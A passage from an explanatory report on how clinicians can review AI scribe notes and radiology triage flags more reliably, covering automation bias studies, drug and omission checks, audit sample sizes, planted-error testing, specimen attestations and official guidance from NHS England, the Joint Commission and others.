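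A doctor who writes the plan herself can still forget something, and she loses some of the time the scribe would have saved. But the plan is where a wrong or missing line is most likely to change what happens to the patient, so it makes sense for her to write that section.

### Showing where the AI found something

The way software displays a result may also change how often people follow its mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with fake AI results. In one session, the supposed AI drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an X-ray abnormal. The comparison here is with the session that also kept the AI's results on record but showed no boxes.

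| | No AI | AI without boxes | AI with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer on 4 patients the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-up on 8 healthy patients the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The fall in missed cancers seems odd, because the AI had called those four X-rays normal and so put no box on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving more attention for the X-rays without boxes. Practice could also explain it, since the radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in every session and the session with boxes always came last. Five radiologists each read the four X-rays with missed cancers, so the whole difference is two or three readings out of 20.

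The fall in needless follow-ups could easily be due to chance. The data don't support the claim by Watts, an imaging manager who wrote a commentary on the experiment, that even a box around a wrong finding made radiologists better. The better argument for boxes is that radiologists caught more of the cancers the AI had correctly flagged with them. Triage software in the FDA's class can't offer this benefit because it isn't allowed to mark the original image.

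Other ways of explaining an AI's answer have a mixed record. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations didn't reduce the harm. It also cites a test in which some methods for highlighting disease on chest X-rays located it poorly, which might be worse than showing no highlight.

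When Watts had to decide whether a group of 19 hospitals should store the software's boxes with each mammogram, he chose to let radiologists see the boxes and then delete them. A hospital that wants the results for audits could keep them in a quality database outside the patient's file. Radiologists who know about the database may still react to it as they would to a permanent record.

### Linking the draft to the recording

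Linking each sentence of a draft note to the moment in the visit that supports it would solve part of the evidence problem. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask whether the clinician can review the transcript after the software produces the note, and how long each type of data is kept.

Links should make invented content quicker to check. If the doctor clicked on "denies jaw pain", she would find no such exchange. To check "fifty milligrams", she would need the audio, because a misheard dose looks the same in the transcript as in the note. The software that drafts the note may also choose the links, and it could attach a false sentence to a similar-sounding passage. It is not yet known whether links help doctors catch more errors or only make drafts look better supported.

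Software could help reviewers catch omissions by highlighting the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use. But doctors deliberately leave out much of what people say, so most of the highlights would be greetings and repetition. Filtering them for clinical facts brings back the problem Fox and colleagues ran into, where software gave warnings on about one in five apparently sound notes.

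Links are also of little use to a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that someone who understands the language may need to confirm a scribe's translation.

### Confirming drugs, diagnoses and the plan separately

Taylor and colleagues give seven examples of errors that UC Davis doctors placed in the two most harmful categories. Five involve a wrong drug instruction, dose or diagnosis. The examples don't show how often each kind of error occurs, but they support the advice in Bala's *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (2026) to check medications and diagnoses first. Bala, who contributes analysis through a medical billing company, offers this as a rule of thumb and hasn't tested it.

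Doctors would probably come to click a tick box beside each drug as automatically as they dismiss warnings about drug interactions. It would take them less effort if software compared the draft with the prescriptions. If the draft listed fifty milligrams and the prescription fifteen, the software would show the doctor both doses and make her choose. It would show her nothing if everything matched. The same comparison could have caught "Continue tacrolimus" if Yazdany had already cancelled the prescription.

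The software should build the checklist from the prescriptions and the existing list of diagnoses, because a checklist built from the draft would omit anything missing from the draft. It would still miss parts of the plan that never become prescriptions, such as advice to buy aspirin or to come back at once if the patient's sight changes.

### Asking about what is missing

Clinicians at Irvine told Guo and colleagues that drafts often left out symptoms the patient had denied, and sometimes negative screening results. If the note for the woman with sore shoulders leaves out that she had no blurred vision, the next doctor can't tell from the note whether anyone asked about it.

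Guo and colleagues recommend a standardised checklist that specifies what clinicians should verify and how. Its questions would need to be narrow, such as "Does the note record what you told the patient to do if her sight changes?" They would also have to vary by specialty. Rheumatologists, for instance, complained that drafts left out how active a disease was and reduced a discussion of side effects to a vague mention of "risks".

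Such prompts could create new errors. If clicking "yes" makes the software add a sentence saying the doctor gave the warning, a hurried doctor will sometimes record one she never gave. Making her type or dictate the sentence would be slower but safer. A fixed list may also lead her to check only what is on it, much as AI marks drew radiologists' eyes away from the rest of the breast.

For a head scan without a flag, the prompt could remind the radiologist what the software doesn't look for, such as a tumour. Like the prompts for notes, this is plausible but untested.

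### Time set aside for review

A doctor who reads at 238 words a minute, the speed Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed, could read a 300-word draft in about 75 seconds, leaving about 45 seconds of a two-minute review to look something up. Two minutes of review after each of twenty visits takes 40 minutes a day, the length of two or three appointments. Bala's advice is to protect the time the AI saves and not "spend it twice".

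NHS England's guidance for buyers mentions that City Health Care Partnership protected the saved time for education and training, which is worthwhile but doesn't help anyone check a draft.

Two minutes of review right after each visit probably help more than 40 minutes at the end of the day, because the doctor still remembers what she said. The next patient is usually waiting, so the clinic has to schedule this time in advance. Protected time may well be the most important of these changes, but evidence that it helps doctors catch more errors is lacking too.

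### What edit and disagreement rates can show

After changing how doctors review, a hospital needs to know whether they catch more errors. The measures that are easiest to collect come from logs. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes over time. More heavy editing could mean that a software update has made the drafts worse. More unedited notes could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors are checking them less carefully, so the hospital also needs ratings of the drafts themselves. Doctors at UC Davis took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, so asking for one a day is reasonable.

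Doctors can easily game the unedited rate. If a manager questions a doctor about her unedited notes, she can make a trivial edit to each, such as deleting a comma. At the National Academies workshop, Jodyn Platt quoted the principle that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The unedited rate is therefore most informative when nobody's pay or reputation depends on it. Another problem, according to Lee's slides, is that hospitals build dashboards without the staff to act on them.

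The rate at which radiologists disagree with AI can be compared with the rate at which they disagree with each other. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites rates of 1% to 3% between radiologists in an everyday mix of cases. Disagreement with software can be higher or lower for reasons unrelated to careful reading. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings on chest X-rays as radiologists did with its help. Most such software analyzes only the front view, while a radiologist can also use the side view to dismiss a doubtful spot. A high disagreement rate may therefore mainly reflect excessive flagging by the software.

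A radiologist who wants to look independent can also reject a few doubtful flags, some of which will be correct.

Software can compare each report with the AI's findings and send an alert only when they differ, as *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes. This would catch a bleed that the AI found and the radiologist left out of the report, but not one that both missed.

### Auditing 150 signed notes

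An audit can find errors that the doctor and the AI both missed, because someone else checks the signed note against the recording. The auditors should not know who signed the note, and the hospital should decide what counts as a serious error before the audit starts.

Suppose they check 150 signed notes chosen at random and find no serious error. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all signed notes has a serious error, the chance of drawing 150 notes without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. For a true rate of 1%, that is 22%, so the clean result could easily be luck. For 2%, it is just under 5%, which makes 2% the upper 95% limit. (A quick approximation is three divided by the number of notes. A two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter, would reach 2.4%.)

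| Serious errors found in 150 notes | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 4.1% |

At a hospital that signs 100,000 notes a year, 2% would be 2,000 notes with a serious error. To bring the limit down to 0.5%, the auditors would need to check about 600 notes and find no serious errors. If visits last 15 minutes, listening to 150 recordings takes about 38 hours, and listening to 600 would take 150 hours.

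How much a clean audit shows about review depends on the share of drafts that had serious errors. If 5.3% had them, as at UC Davis, doctors must have removed at least 62% of the errors to bring the rate down to 2%. If only 3% had them, doctors might have removed as few as a third. The hospital should therefore keep the original drafts and audit them too. At the UC Davis rate, the 150 drafts would contain about eight serious errors. Even if doctors had fixed all eight, the upper limit for the share of serious errors they miss would be 31%.

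The calculation also assumes that the auditors find every error. In the *CARE* study, clinicians who had the source document in front of them found only about half of the omissions. If the auditors found half of the serious errors, the upper limit would double to about 4%. Having two auditors check each note independently would help find more errors, and mixing in some notes with known errors would show how many the auditors find.

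A hospital-wide audit reveals little about any one doctor. If 50 doctors write equal numbers of notes, the audit's 150 notes will include about three from each. At the UC Davis rate of serious errors, a doctor who signed every draft unread would have an 85% chance of having none in her three notes.

Departments can spoil the audit by choosing which notes to submit, as can doctors who know in advance which visits will be audited. Routine deletion of recordings can also spoil it, though less deliberately. NHS England's guidance for staff says that organisations could delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital could use that exception by selecting visits at random before the doctor signs, keeping those recordings and deleting the rest. It would have to change what it tells patients, because staff using NHS England's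 suggested script promise that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes.

An audit of 150 is far too small for scans. If radiologists in the embolism rollout missed 20% of the embolisms on unflagged scans, an audit of 150 scans that the AI had not flagged and the radiologists had read as clear would have about an even chance of finding no missed embolisms.

### Planting known errors

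Testing with planted errors requires a much smaller sample, because every test includes an error to catch. The hospital gives the doctor a draft with a known error and checks whether she corrects it. Biro and colleagues used this method for messages, with invented patients.

Notes are harder to test, because the doctor's memory of the visit is part of what the test should measure. The software would have to add an error to the draft note from her own visit, keep the original, and hold the note back after she signs until someone has removed the error. If that last step failed, the hospital would have put a false statement in a real patient's record. A visit with an actor avoids this danger, but the doctor will probably realise it is a test and read more carefully.

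Test errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. A wrong drug name is simple to plant, but an omission is harder to create. Fox and colleagues failed in 44% of their attempts to remove a fact cleanly from a note. A hospital that plants mostly wrong drugs will measure how well doctors catch wrong drugs and learn little about omissions. Planted errors also need to be rare, because doctors who see one every day will stay more alert than usual. This helps patients but makes the measured catch rate too high.

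Results for one doctor are imprecise. If she catches seven of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The hospital would do better to pool results across doctors and use them to compare two designs of the review step, for instance by giving half of its doctors a prompt about missing information. Pooling would also give doctors less reason to warn each other about the tests.

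For imaging, the hospital could take an old scan with a confirmed embolism that the software doesn't flag, and put it in a radiologist's worklist under a test name. Reading it would take her about five minutes. Someone would have to intercept her report before she alerted a ward about the test patient.

### Two specimen attestations

An attestation can support these tests if it lists what the clinician did. The two attestations below are illustrations that no hospital or regulator has approved.

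> **Illustration: visit note.** I read the whole note after my last edit. I compared the drugs and doses with my prescriptions, and the diagnoses and plan with what I remember of the visit. I looked for symptoms and advice that the note left out. I did / did not check part of the note against the recording or transcript.

> **Illustration: triaged scan.** I checked all the images, including for conditions the AI does not search for. I did / did not compare them with an earlier scan. I reached my conclusion before / after seeing the AI's result. The AI flagged / did not flag this scan, and I agree / disagree.

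An investigator could check several of these statements against a log, which might show when the doctor last changed the note, whether she opened the transcript and when the radiologist first saw the flag, but nothing would show how hard the doctor searched her memory. The software should start with every choice blank and accept "did not" as an answer, because honest people in a hurry will make false statements if the form accepts only "did".

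The radiologist's statement that she decided before seeing the AI might also help her in court, if real jurors think like the mock jurors did. That gives her a reason to make the statement even if it is false, so the hospital has reason to check it.

The wording is long for something doctors would see 4,000 times a year, and they would soon stop reading it. The system could instead ask for the full statement on a random one in twenty notes, about once a day, and a plain signature on the rest. Doctors wouldn't know whether a note required the full statement until they tried to sign it.

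### How official guidance compares

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) comes closest to the specimen for notes. It instructs clinicians to review the scribe's summary for hallucinations, over-summarisation, missing information and bias, ideally as soon as the visit ends. It also instructs them to label the record as AI-assisted, report near misses, and keep notes on the scribe's performance to discuss with colleagues. The label shows that AI was involved, but the scenario doesn't call for a record of what the clinician checked. A companion scenario from the Commission covers AI that interprets medical images.

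HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reported in March that NHS England had launched guidance for staff. The guidance offers a line for the end of a letter, stating that a scribe helped to write it and that the professional responsible has reviewed it. This tells the patient more than a signature does, but it does not specify a review step that anyone could test. The instructions to staff are stronger because they must check the notes every time, soon enough for a meaningful review, and correct errors before anything enters the record.

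Unlike the specimens, NHS England's guidance for buyers also includes tasks for the organisation. It calls for ongoing audits of clinical documentation, and for monitoring data that the organisation collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer. Auditing signed notes against recordings would fit both requests.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued joint guidance on 17 September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. The two organisations describe it as an initial, high-level document. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary, lists the guidance's core recommendations as governance committees, validation on local patients and workflows, and continuous monitoring for drift, worsening performance or bias. It also notes that the guidance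 leaves many details to health care organisations. The specimens would fit these recommendations, but a hospital could follow the recommendations without asking for any attestation.

The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the guidance encourages regular validation and testing of AI tools. Such testing would reveal an AI scribe that has started to confuse drug names, but the hospital would also need to test its doctors to find out whether they have stopped noticing such errors.

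Bernstein and colleagues quote the American College of Radiology's position that AI is never "in place of" radiologists and that they will have "a key role in the supervision of AI". A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the flag and one who glances at the scan afterwards could both claim to be supervising. The specimen for a scan would at least record which of these the radiologist did.

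More detailed American advice has followed. CHAI (2026) announced an implementation playbook and a testing and evaluation framework for ambient scribes, and the Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certificate in responsible AI use. To earn the certificate, hospitals must demonstrate governance, safeguards, monitoring and education, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A hospital applying for it would give better evidence of review by reporting the share of planted errors its doctors catch than by submitting a policy that tells them to read their notes.
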